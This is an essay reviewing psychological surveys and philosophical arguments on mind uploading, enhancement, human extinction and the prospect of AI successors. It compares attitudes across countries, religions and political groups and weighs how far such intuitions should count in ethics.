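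These results suggest that people might see an upload as the same person, because it keeps the person's memories and character. But if the original person is still alive, both have the same memories and character, at least at first, so those criteria don't distinguish them. People might then choose the biological person because of the body, or count both as the same person. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) examines a claim that people can think of one person as several individuals at the same time.

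Researchers can also test whether people think an upload is the same person as the original by asking whether it owes the original's debts. If Anna owes a bank $10,000, anyone who thinks that the upload is Anna should expect it to pay. UC Santa Barbara's *When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?* describes research led by the psychologist John Protzko on whether obligations such as debts follow a mind into a new body, which found that the answer depended on who was asked.

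We can't settle the matter by asking the upload. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving the dying or dead in the hope of future revival, and asked whether brain emulation would be genuine revival. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would be just as enthusiastic, because it is faithful. The story about Emma's neurons has the same problem. She confirms at every step that she still feels the same, but participants could reasonably think she would say so whether or not she was still the same person.

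A person may also oppose uploading because they think they would survive it. The biostasis survey mentions the danger of your mind running on an operating system owned by someone who doesn't have your interests at heart. That is frightening only if the uploaded mind can suffer, and more so if that mind is you. Disapproval of uploading therefore doesn't show that someone thinks the upload is a mere copy.

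### Restoring an ability and exceeding the normal range

Smaller changes to the body and brain raise the question of when a person stops seeming human. Researchers often distinguish between restoring a lost ability and raising an ability above the normal range. For example, a brain implant might restore a paralysed person's ability to move an arm, or improve a healthy person's memory so much that they could memorise a book in an hour.

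The consumer researchers Noah Castelo, Bernd Schmitt and Miklos Sarvary found that participants saw people who used a product to boost their mental abilities beyond normal levels as more like robots, but not people who used it to regain lost abilities. We can learn little about identity from these judgments of humanness, since you could think your sister had become more like a robot without doubting that she was still your sister.

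Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans found a similar pattern for brain implants. People were much more willing to accept a chip that helps paralysed people move than one that makes healthy people think faster. Highly religious Americans were more wary of enhancement than others.

But people don't always prefer restoring abilities to enhancing them. *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (2026) surveyed 1,001 people about avatars, which are robotic or virtual bodies that a person controls from a distance. Of these people, 64.5% accepted avatars as additional bodies for people with reduced mobility, 68.7% accepted them for new ways of learning or reasoning, and 77.5% accepted them for speaking with people in other languages. One reason may be that you can stop using an avatar whenever you like, while a brain implant changes you. The sample had six groups of similar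 size, including Emiratis, Southern Asians and Westerners, so the percentages don't represent any one country.

The line between restoring and exceeding also depends on what we compare a person with. Suppose an implant gives a 75-year-old woman the memory she had at 25. It restores what she has lost, but she now remembers far more than is normal for her age. If the same implant gives a 25-year-old man with a poor memory the same ability, it doesn't restore anything, because he never had a better memory. An experiment could describe both people and ask how human each one seems. Any difference in their ratings would have to come from their age or where they started, because they end up with the same ability.

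People can also object to enhancement without thinking it makes anyone less human. Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people condemned cognitive enhancement because they worried about safety, fairness and social pressure. Giving everyone free access would address the worry about fairness, but it might increase the social pressure, since anyone who refused would fall behind. It also would not reassure someone who thinks enhanced people are no longer fully human.

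### Gradual change, sudden change and everyone at once

The experiments with Emma do not isolate the effect of gradual change, which may seem easier to survive than sudden change because there is no single moment at which the old person disappears. Her rating increased most when chips gradually replaced her neurons, but that version also made her a childhood friend who had once been human and still had her biological body. Any of these details could have raised the rating, even if surgeons had replaced her whole brain at once.

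The studies of the scientist don't show whether speed matters, because his neurons are replaced one by one in every version. Researchers could test this by keeping Emma's human past and her body the same, and telling some participants that the change took ten years and others that it took a second. They could then ask separately whether she is human, whether she is still Emma and whether she feels anything. Speed might well affect only whether participants think she is still Emma.

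Both sets of studies are about one person in a world full of ordinary humans. People who approve of the scientist's choice might be horrified if everyone made it. One upload leaves humanity as it was, and people may think the scientist has the right to risk his own life. If everyone uploaded, nobody could go back to the old way of living, and some people would probably have uploaded under pressure.

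Doubt about consciousness also matters far more in the second case. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that uploads feel nothing. If the scientist uploads, there is a 10% chance that one person's experiences end. If all 8 billion people upload, there is a 10% chance that everyone's experiences end, because either all uploads are conscious or none are. Someone could therefore let a dying friend upload and still vote against uploading humanity, while holding the same view of what an upload is.

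To study this, researchers could tell one group that a single person has freely chosen to upload, another that half of humanity has, and a third that everyone has, then ask each group how good or bad the result is. They could also ask the third group whether humanity has become extinct. Participants who say it has, but don't think the result is bad, would be people who object to extinction more because of the loss of people than because the species ends.

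## Comparisons across countries, religions and political groups

In a study by Coleman and colleagues, Americans and Chinese people gave almost the same answers about whether human extinction would be bad. Opinions about AI vary much more. In one small survey, Chinese respondents were much more enthusiastic than Americans about AI that has feelings and acts independently. Within the United States, liberals have become much more worried than conservatives that AI will end humanity.

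### Extinction in the United States and China

Coleman and colleagues surveyed Americans in July 2022 and Chinese people in February 2023. The required likelihood is how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to be the top priority.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 185 | 143 |
| Extinction would be bad | 68.6% | 69.9% |
| Neither good nor bad | 24.9% | 21.0% |
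| Good | 6.5% | 9.1% |
| Median estimate of its likelihood | 5% | 15% |
| Average estimate of its likelihood | 20.1% | 22.5% |
| Median required likelihood | 30% | 40% |
| Required likelihood above own estimate | 71.4% | 64.3% |

The researchers had expected lower estimates of the likelihood in China, because collectivist societies may worry less about technology and be more optimistic about the future. The Chinese median was instead three times the American median, but this difference and the difference in required likelihood could both be due to chance (*p* = 0.10 and *p* = 0.41, respectively). The averages are much closer than the medians because a minority of Americans gave very high estimates.

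The shares of Chinese and American participants who called extinction bad differ by only 1.3 percentage points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points. The true Chinese share could be anywhere from about 9 points lower than the American share to 11 points higher. The surveys make a large difference between the countries unlikely, at least among people who join online panels, but they are too small to show that the two countries agree. Only 13 Chinese participants and 12 Americans called extinction good, which is too few to compare.

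The samples also came from different survey companies, and far more of the Chinese recruits failed the attention check. In the seven months between the surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and China abandoned its zero-COVID policy, either of which could have changed people's expectations. The Americans estimated the chance of extinction in the next 100 years, while the Chinese estimated it for "this century", which had only 77 years left. The shorter period should have lowered the Chinese estimates, so it can't explain why their median was higher. But any of these differences could hide a real disagreement between the countries or create a false one.

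Translation also makes comparison difficult. Coleman and colleagues used professional translators and had a native speaker check the Mandarin version. "Human extinction" is fairly concrete, but related terms are harder to translate. According to SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025), the usual Chinese term for "existential risk" is *shengcun fengxian*, literally "survival risk", which could make readers think of their own survival rather than that of the species.

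In their four-country survey, Randle and Eckersley asked only about the likelihood of extinction, and only in English-speaking countries. The University of Wollongong's *Many fear the worst for humanity* reports that 30% of the Americans put the chance of humans being wiped out within a century at 50% or more, compared with 24% of the whole sample. It suggests that American Christian fundamentalism explains the difference. 47% of the Americans also believed that humanity faces a final conflict between good and evil.

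### What people in different countries want from AI

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one future use of AI, such as managing a home or protecting wildlife, and then chose between pairs of descriptions of the ideal AI. The table shows how many preferred the more active or more human-like option.

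| The ideal AI... | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| has a tangible form, such as a body | 28% | 34% | 66% |
| needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Ge and colleagues attribute this to how people see themselves. In European American culture, people tend to think of themselves as separate from their surroundings and want to control them. In Chinese culture, people more often see themselves as part of their surroundings and are happy to be influenced by them. A pilot study with different participants supported this explanation. Its Chinese participants wanted the environment to have more influence on the person than either American group did.

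However, the Chinese participants didn't want to give up control of AI. Based on the published averages, they rated the importance of human control at about 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.2 among European Americans. The difference was larger for the importance of feeling connected to the AI, which Chinese participants rated at about 3.8 and European Americans at 2.6. The Chinese sample was nine years younger on average, and younger people preferred more active AI, but the correlation with age was weak (−0.24). By a rough calculation, age explains no more than a seventh of the gap.

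African Americans and European Americans differed by 20 percentage points on whether AI should have autonomy, so contrasting "the West" with "the East" can hide differences within a single country.

People often say that the Japanese are more accepting of robots because of Shinto, the traditional Japanese religion, in which natural things can have a spirit. Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, tested this with 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese people. Participants rated how acceptable it was to mistreat a robot in 13 situations, such as firing a pellet gun at it. The Japanese objected more on average (*d* = 0.54), but the two groups overlapped a lot. A randomly chosen Japanese participant would object more than a randomly chosen American about 65% of the time.

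The results partly support the explanation based on Shinto. In Japan, people who were more religious cared more about robots, as did people who treated objects as if they were alive. In the United States, religious people and people who saw humans as the centre of the world cared less about robots. Ikari and colleagues note that Judaism, Christianity and Islam teach that humans have a special place in creation. In both countries, people's views about humans and objects explained their care for robots better than their religious belief or attendance did.

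Attitudes toward chatbots show a similar pattern. *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025) found that, compared with students of European background, students of East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more, relative to talking to a human. Differences in exposure to chatbots didn't fully account for this, according to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. The participants were judging imaginary conversations, so they might react differently to real ones.

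Chinese people also seem more optimistic about AI in general. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* cites a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. In the student survey, misaligned AI came last among possible causes of human extinction. Yet 85% of the students wanted the government to regulate AI, so their optimism may depend on someone keeping AI under control.

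### Acceptance of AI as a successor

None of these results shows that people in East Asia would be more willing to let AI replace humanity. In all six uses that Ge and colleagues described, AI worked for people or alongside them. People who want an AI that needs human care presumably also want humans to be around to provide it. The Japanese participants who objected to shooting at robots may object at least as much to robots shooting at people.

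The belief that objects can have a spirit could make people either more or less accepting of AI replacing humanity. If humans are only one kind of living thing among many, their disappearance may seem less terrible, especially if other minds remain. But a person who believes that everything has its place in the world might think it wrong for one kind of being to push out another.

People's views on the benefits of AI may be separate from their views on human extinction. In the Ipsos poll, the United States and China were 43 percentage points apart on the benefits of AI, but Coleman and colleagues found that nearly equal shares of Americans and Chinese called extinction bad.

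A direct test would need larger samples and the same survey company in each country. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) shows that this is practical. It used an Ipsos survey from January 2026 of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan, the United States and five members of the European Union. Its questions covered military AI, general attitudes to AI and trust in the major powers. With samples that large, the margin of error on a difference between two countries would be about 4 percentage points instead of 10. A similar survey could describe a peaceful future in which conscious AIs succeed humanity and ask people in each country how good or bad it would be.

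### Belief in the end times

In April 2022, Pew Research Center surveyed 10,156 American adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. Pew's *About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe humanity is 'living in the end times'* (2022) reports that 39% held this belief. The share was 76% among members of historically Black Protestant churches and 63% among evangelicals, but most Catholics and mainline Protestants disagreed.

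In Tonn's survey, Protestants were less likely than secular people to expect human extinction. This is consistent with believing in the end times, because many Christians believe that a renewed world with people in it will follow.

*Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, cites an Ipsos poll in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near, and 8% expected it in December 2012. Some people who say this may not fully believe it, since few of them seem to have taken out large loans that they expected never to repay.

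Beliefs about the end of the world are linked to how people respond to global risks. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. About a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. Each participant read about one randomly chosen type of risk, such as environmental disasters or dangerous technology. They rated how severe it was and said how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget.

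People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe. UBC Psychology reports that they also supported more extreme action, while people who thought God or another supernatural force was in control were less supportive of it. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that these links remained after accounting for conservatism and religious fundamentalism. The survey can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes, but it does show that believers in the apocalypse are not one group. Someone who expects a nuclear war and someone who expects the Second Coming may both say that the end is near but want opposite policies.

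The researchers were puzzled to find that people who thought the end of the world would be good were more willing to tolerate the risks, but also more willing to support extreme action against them. This could be partly because some participants agree with most statements, so they score high on both. Billet told DW that people who expect a utopia and believe they have a role in bringing it about can tolerate threats that distress others. Such people might welcome drastic measures as part of that role.

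Belief in an immortal soul may also matter, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears because it concerns how likely people think the end of the world is, not how bad they think it would be. In the five studies that found believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios, "accepting" meant agreeing with an article that predicted the end. Believers agreed more even in a version with 74 participants, described in Levesque (2016), *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios*, in which the end was 50 to 200 years away, too late to kill participants' friends and families.

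Agreement fell among believers when researchers had first asked them to think about living on through their influence on the world. Even people who expect their souls to survive may dislike the idea that everything they leave behind will disappear.

### Fatalism and the duty to care for the Earth

A religion can give people reasons both to prevent a catastrophe and not to worry about it. Pew Research Center (2022) found that most American adults, including most Christians, think God gave humans a duty to care for the Earth. But highly religious Americans were less concerned than others about global warming. K-LOVE's *Poll*, a report on the survey, says religious people who weren't worried gave reasons such as "God is in control of the climate".

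The two ideas are compatible. A farmer can believe that God decides whether the harvest is good and still think it's a sin not to plough. Whether someone acts on a global risk may depend on which of these ideas comes to mind, or on whether they think God might work through human efforts.

The belief that God made humans in his image could have a similar double effect on attitudes to AI succession. It gives believers a strong reason to think no machine could take humanity's place. But if they conclude that God would never let machines replace us, they may see no need to prevent it. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger. Highly religious Americans are more wary of human enhancement, which suggests they value humanity as it is, but enhancement is a choice and succession might not be.

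Expecting the end soon could also make long-term policies seem pointless. The political scientists David Barker and David Bearce argue that people who expect the Second Coming have less reason to make sacrifices now for benefits in the distant future. Beliefnet reports that in Pew's survey, 51% of people who believed in the end times called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62% of those who didn't.

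Politics may explain some of that gap. Pew Research Center concluded that party matters more than religion for views on the climate, and it found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe in the end times. Black Protestants would be a good test, because they are especially likely to believe in the end times but mostly vote Democratic. If the believers among them were less worried about the climate than other Black Protestants, party could hardly explain the difference.

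### Liberals, conservatives and fear of AI

According to YouGov, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, liberals were much more worried than conservatives. Other polls suggest that a political gap has opened, although their questions differed and some surveys compared parties rather than ideologies.

| Survey | Attitude | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
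|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |

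The 2025 figures come from Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which reports that Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political views had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, so the gap may have opened mostly in 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) puts independents between the parties, with 45% calling the risks very serious.

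A change in wording could raise or lower all of a poll's figures, but it can't easily explain why concern rose by 19 points among liberals and stayed the same among conservatives, unless the two groups understood the new wording differently. Another possible explanation is that different people now call themselves liberal. Pollsters could rule that out by following the same people over several years.

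However, "concerned" is vague. Someone could become more concerned because they now think extinction is more likely, or because they have come to see AI as a cause that people like them should care about, even if their estimate of the risk hasn't changed. A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* thought that YouGov's wording probably biases the results.

The second could happen through party cues, where people adopt the positions of politicians and commentators they trust. If conservatives associate the AI industry with a Republican administration, criticism of AI may sound like criticism of their own side, while liberals may find it easier to believe. This would explain the timing, but none of these polls tested it. An experiment could show everyone the same warning about AI and randomly attribute it to a Republican senator, a Democratic senator or a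 scientist.

Some evidence suggests that the messenger affects how convincing people find a warning about AI. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Respondents supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, so people who disagree about extinction may still agree on regulation.

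Distrust of AI companies could lead people to believe their executives' warnings, as admissions of danger, or to dismiss them as advertising for a very powerful product. The distrust that Quinnipiac University found is too widespread to be confined to one party. But it could still have grown faster among liberals, or led liberals to think of extinction and conservatives to think of censorship or lost jobs.

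In March 2026, 71% of very liberal Americans had used AI, compared with 61% of very conservative ones, according to YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026). Never having tried AI therefore doesn't explain why liberals worry more about it. But only 18% of the very liberal used it regularly, compared with 28% of the very conservative. Regular use may reassure people, or worried people may use it less often.

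The American pattern may not apply elsewhere. When Rethink Priorities asked British adults for three likely causes of extinction, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to mention AI. They were also much less likely to mention climate change, which left more of their three answers for other causes. Rethink Priorities therefore warns against concluding that Reform voters are more worried about AI.

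### Age, gender and education

Young Americans use AI the most but are becoming more worried about it. In YouGov's March survey, 73% of adults under 30 had used AI, compared with 52% of those aged 65 and older. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that young adults' excitement about AI has also fallen. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be making young Americans more relaxed about it, even if that is why people in East Asia are more relaxed.

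Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since. While the national figure held steady, Republicans became less concerned and Democrats became more concerned, catching up with them.

Gender differences are small. Clearer Thinking found that women and more spiritual people were slightly more concerned about AI, but its full statistical model explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Among the elite Chinese students, men were slightly more optimistic than women.

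In Britain, men and more educated people were more likely to name nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction. Men were less likely to name climate change, and so were older people, though the effect of age was modest. If 58% of one age group named it, the model would predict about 51% among otherwise similar people 20 years older. In the United States, people without a college degree and people with lower incomes were more likely to believe in the end times.

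All of these differences concern which dangers people expect or worry about. They don't show whether men and women, or young and old people, differ in how bad they think human extinction would be.

### Populations missing from the research

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, with some from Britain, China and Japan. Very little evidence covers how people in Africa, South Asia, Latin America or the Middle East judge extinction or AI succession. Tonn's early survey reached 24 countries but averaged only 24 respondents in each. Online surveys also miss people without internet access, who have had little contact with AI and may be the most exposed to some global catastrophes.

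The research on religion has a similar gap. Billet and colleagues surveyed only nonreligious people and members of the Abrahamic faiths, and only in North America. Petrova's article mentions societies that see time as a cycle and people who believe in reincarnation as subjects for future research. A Hindu or Buddhist who expects to be reborn, perhaps as an animal or in another world, might not see the last human death as the end of anyone's existence. A Buddhist might still consider human extinction a disaster, because many Buddhists see a human life as a rare chance to reach enlightenment.

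## Whether these intuitions should count in ethics

Most people who answer survey questions about extinction probably give the answer that seems right to them, without working it out from a theory. Philosophers often call such a judgment an intuition, and they disagree about how much we can learn about right and wrong from intuitions.

An intuition can serve as evidence of what is right, as data about what people value, or as a claim to be heard when a society makes a decision. Suppose a town council wants to fell an old oak and plant ten finer trees, and the residents object. Their objection may be evidence that felling the oak would be wrong. It also shows that they love the tree, and because they live there, they should have a say in the decision.

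If a psychologist then shows that the residents' objection to felling the oak comes from nostalgia, the objection may be weaker evidence that felling it is wrong. But nostalgia is a way of valuing something, so the council now knows more about what residents value. The residents still get a vote, since democracies don't ask voters to prove that their preferences have respectable causes. Likewise, someone who opposes an AI-run future only because they dislike machines still has a stake in the decision, since they would have to live with the result.

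Unstable answers are a more general problem. If the residents oppose the felling in the morning and support it in the afternoon, the council can't even be sure what they value.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. *Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) bases one on two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you intervene. Most people think you should throw a switch that sends it down another track, where it will kill one person. But most think you shouldn't push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it, though this would also kill one person and save five.

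The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged cases like these. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the case involved harming someone up close. People who approved of such harm when it saved more lives took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. Singer, who called these results preliminary, suggests that we evolved a strong reaction to pushing people but none to throwing switches because our ancestors lived in small groups where all violence was hand to hand.

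The argument has four steps:

1. People judge the two cases differently because the thought of pushing someone triggers an emotional reaction.
2. This reaction depends on how close and personal the killing is, and largely ignores how many people die.
3. The number of deaths matters morally, but the closeness of the killing doesn't.
4. The reaction is therefore poor evidence that pushing the stranger is wrong.

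A belief can be true even if the evidence for it is poor, so there may be some other good reason not to push the stranger. But in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene gives grounds for distrusting the reasons people offer. In one experiment he describes, people tended to choose whatever was on the right of a display, then gave sensible-sounding reasons that had nothing to do with its position.

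Step 3 is a moral claim, which no brain scan can establish. Singer accepts this, but he has to explain why the same argument doesn't discredit the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. Sommers (2009) calls it "tricky business" to debunk other people's intuitions while sparing one's own. Singer answers that evolution gave us no general love of strangers, so the idea that everyone's good counts equally probably doesn't come from evolution and may come from reason.

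But culture can also shape our intuitions. Singer himself traces common views about suicide and abortion to nearly 2,000 years of Christianity. A critic could say the same of the belief that everyone counts equally, since Christians have long taught that every soul matters to God.

### Overlooking future people

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people neglect the long-term future when they compare extinction with near-extinction. A debunker would argue that this neglect makes their judgments poor evidence of how bad extinction is, but that argument depends on a moral judgment that future people matter.

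Many participants seem to have rejected their own first intuitions, since they apparently changed their answers after only a reminder that humanity could have a long future. If they were sincere, their first answers would have been mistakes by their own standards.

Others read the reminder and still judged near-extinction to be the bigger step. If they thought about the lost future and gave it no weight, they didn't overlook it. To call them mistaken, the debunker has to assume that it's good for additional happy people to exist, which philosophers dispute.

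Many ordinary people seem to accept that assumption. Caviola and colleagues describe a study by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought that the prospect of a life full of happiness and the prospect of a life full of suffering were both morally relevant. Only 15% thought that suffering was relevant but happiness wasn't. This suggests that people who overlook future lives would often care about them on reflection, but that inference relies on one intuition to check another.

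### Favouring humans over equal minds

The preference for humans is harder to debunk. Participants in the rescue experiments took mental capacity into account, but they also gave weight to species. Anyone debunking the preference has to argue that species doesn't matter in itself, and these participants haven't accepted that.

The evolutionary explanation doesn't fit well either. Singer argues that evolution did not make us care about others merely because they belong to our species. Early humans mostly competed with other humans, and selection between whole species is slow and rare. If Singer is right, a general preference for humans must be a by-product of loyalty to smaller groups or come from culture. Young children favour humans less than adults do, which suggests that the preference comes from culture. But people also learn from their culture that slavery is wrong, so a cultural origin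 doesn't by itself discredit a belief.

It is easier to debunk the intuition that harming a monkey is more acceptable than harming an alien with similar abilities. If people have this intuition because we are used to experimenting on monkeys, many participants would probably agree that our habits shouldn't affect how much a monkey matters.

If people reject AI successors only because they doubt that machines can feel, evidence that some AIs are conscious could change their minds without any argument about species.

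### Loyalty to humanity

In *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published after his death, the philosopher Bernard Williams defends putting humans first. He thinks the universe has no point of view from which humans could matter. But humans matter to humans, and he thinks we don't need to claim anything more. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, for example, we try to save them without first asking how intelligent they are.

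Critics reply that a racist could defend favouring white people in the same way. Williams argues that the two attitudes work differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. These false claims helped keep an unjust system in place. People who favour humans mostly don't offer such claims, because they already treat "they're human" as a reason. Williams admits that favouring humans could still be a prejudice.

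Singer, one of the critics, thinks that killing a person is especially serious because persons are rational and self-aware. Williams asks why those qualities should matter if being human doesn't. If the answer is that we value them, he replies that we also value being human. If the answer is that they are simply better, he suspects that the critics are relying on a leftover belief that the universe has preferences.

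Some utilitarians appeal to an ideal observer who takes on every creature's suffering equally. Williams thinks that even a few seconds of this would be unbearable, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet. However, he considers only an observer who takes on suffering. One who also shared every creature's happiness might want to keep the planet, depending on how much happiness there is and how it should be weighed against the suffering.

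Williams's last thought experiment is the closest to AI succession. Kind, reasonable aliens arrive. They are better than we are at running peaceful societies, and they want to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams thinks opponents of speciesism might have to cooperate on principle. If the aliens then concluded that this part of the universe would be better without us, these opponents couldn't rule out that their wish to resist was another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

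His account fits the finding that most participants wanted a neutral alien to flip a coin. We would expect this choice if participants think humans have special importance to humans but not to everyone.

But some loyalties are indefensible. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, imagine that you can save either your brother or two strangers from drowning. Many people think you may save your brother. But if the one person were instead a stranger of your own race, sharing a race would be no excuse for letting the other two drown. Someone who appeals to loyalty to humanity therefore has to show that being human is more like being family than like being white, and Pugh and colleagues don't think Williams showed this.

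Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that concern for humanity is as basic as the values critics use to attack it, and that someone who cares only about rationality and sentience has no firmer foundation. He finds the arguments for vegetarianism compelling and accepts that an animal could sometimes matter as much as a human or more. He argues that being human counts for something but doesn't try to settle how much, so we can't tell from his view what to do if the successors would be much happier than we are.

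### What the living would lose

The future of humanity may also matter for the sake of people already alive. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He expects we would be horrified and much of what we do would seem pointless. For example, a scientist might stop working on a cancer cure that was still decades away.

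To test whether we would be horrified only because our friends and families would die, Scheffler also considers the situation in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile but nobody dies early. He thinks we would still lose heart, and that even everyday pleasures might mean less to us. Most people live well knowing that they will die, but they might not if they knew that nobody would come after them. Scheffler concludes that, in some ways, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

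If he is right, people can have a good reason to fear extinction without counting future lives. The cancer researcher has little reason to care whether there would have been a billion of those lives or a trillion. A debunker who dismisses people's answers for ignoring the numbers is assuming that extinction would be bad mainly because of how many future lives it would prevent.

Scheffler's argument depends on a guess about how people would react, but people often adapt to terrible news. It also gives little support to Parfit's concern with the next billion years, because few people lose heart when they learn that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Finally, AI successors might be enough for some purposes. A cancer researcher needs there to be patients, but a historian might be happy to leave her archive to digital minds.

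### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), Cohen defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have made an even more beautiful statue of Eve, but only by destroying *David* and reusing its material. Cohen would keep *David* because we value that particular statue, not only the amount of beauty in it.

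We also value things because of our relationship to them, as when a woman keeps a wedding dress she will never wear again. Cohen thinks both kinds of value apply to humans. We are valuable creatures, and we have an additional reason to preserve human beings because "they are us".

Someone who agrees with Cohen could accept that digital minds would have better lives than ours and still refuse to let them replace us. But Cohen doesn't treat the bias as absolute, so we might be right to accept a good enough replacement, though we should regret what we had lost.

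However, Cohen's view may not give us a reason to prevent a peaceful extinction. Pugh and colleagues point out that future humans, unlike us, don't exist. A reason to preserve existing things would therefore protect us without requiring us to have children, unless humanity as a whole counts as an existing thing.

The age of a thing also seems to matter. Suppose Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* and wants to destroy it to make a better statue. Pugh and colleagues find this much easier to accept than destroying *David*, which people have admired for centuries. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) notes that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can explain many such cases by treating historical significance as valuable. Consequentialists could then count humanity's long history in its favour and still support replacing it with something valuable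 enough.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, instead starts from the fact that people become attached to things and suffer when they lose them. This gives people who love humanity a reason to preserve it, but the reason might disappear if later generations no longer cared about humanity.

Another objection is that Cohen has only described status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever happens to exist. On a planet where conscious AIs had come first, anyone who follows Cohen should want to keep them rather than replace them with humans, whereas someone loyal to humans might disagree. If an experiment found that people defend whichever civilisation was there first, it wouldn't settle whether this is bias, as a critic would say, or the right way to value things, as Cohen would.

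### Fitting principles and judgments together

The philosopher John Rawls proposed handling such conflicts by a method he called reflective equilibrium. We compare our general principles with our judgments about particular cases and, where they clash, revise whichever we are less sure of. We repeat this until they fit together.

Many people prefer a small, very happy population to a huge, less happy one, which fits the principle that the best population is the one with the highest average happiness. But this principle also implies that we could improve a world of tortured people by adding others whose torture is slightly milder. Most of us are surer that this is wrong than that the principle is right, so we should revise the principle. We should also distrust the judgments of participants who favoured adding miserable people in particular cases but rejected the idea in general.

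Rawls wanted to start from considered judgments, which are made carefully and without obvious sources of error. The extinction experiments probably didn't collect many of these, since a short reminder of the future changed so many answers. It would be better to find out why the reminder changed people's answers than to average the answers given with and without it, since an average wouldn't tell us what people think on reflection. The new answers deserve more weight if people had noticed something they care about, but not if they were trying to please the researchers.

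Singer objects to reflective equilibrium as a method. He argues that a moral theory is meant to guide action, not to explain our judgments as a scientific theory explains observations, so it could reject all our ordinary judgments and still be better than its rivals. Defenders can reply that reflective equilibrium includes arguments about where our judgments come from, which might lead us to give up any of them. Singer accepts this version but thinks it is so broad that it has almost no content.

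The method is still useful here because it requires us to test the claims in a debunking argument against our other beliefs too. If someone is more certain that humanity should survive than that species is morally irrelevant, the method allows them to reject the claim about species.

### Whether reflection and expertise help

People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and participants told to reflect gave more weight to total happiness. But reflection doesn't always improve people's answers. It can help them notice that making a miserable civilisation larger only adds victims. It can also help them invent better excuses for what they already believed, if Greene is right about how people come up with reasons.

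Another objection to relying on public opinion is that laypeople's judgments about populations are inconsistent and that most people have never heard the main arguments. Philosophers have heard them, but their intuitions can also be distorted. In a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, philosophers judged trolley problems and a choice between ways of saving people from a disease. The order and wording of the cases influenced philosophers as much as other academics. Encouraging people to take their time and consider other descriptions of the case didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who claimed expertise on these questions did no better. The cases weren't about extinction, but it would be surprising if philosophers were more reliable on a less familiar question.

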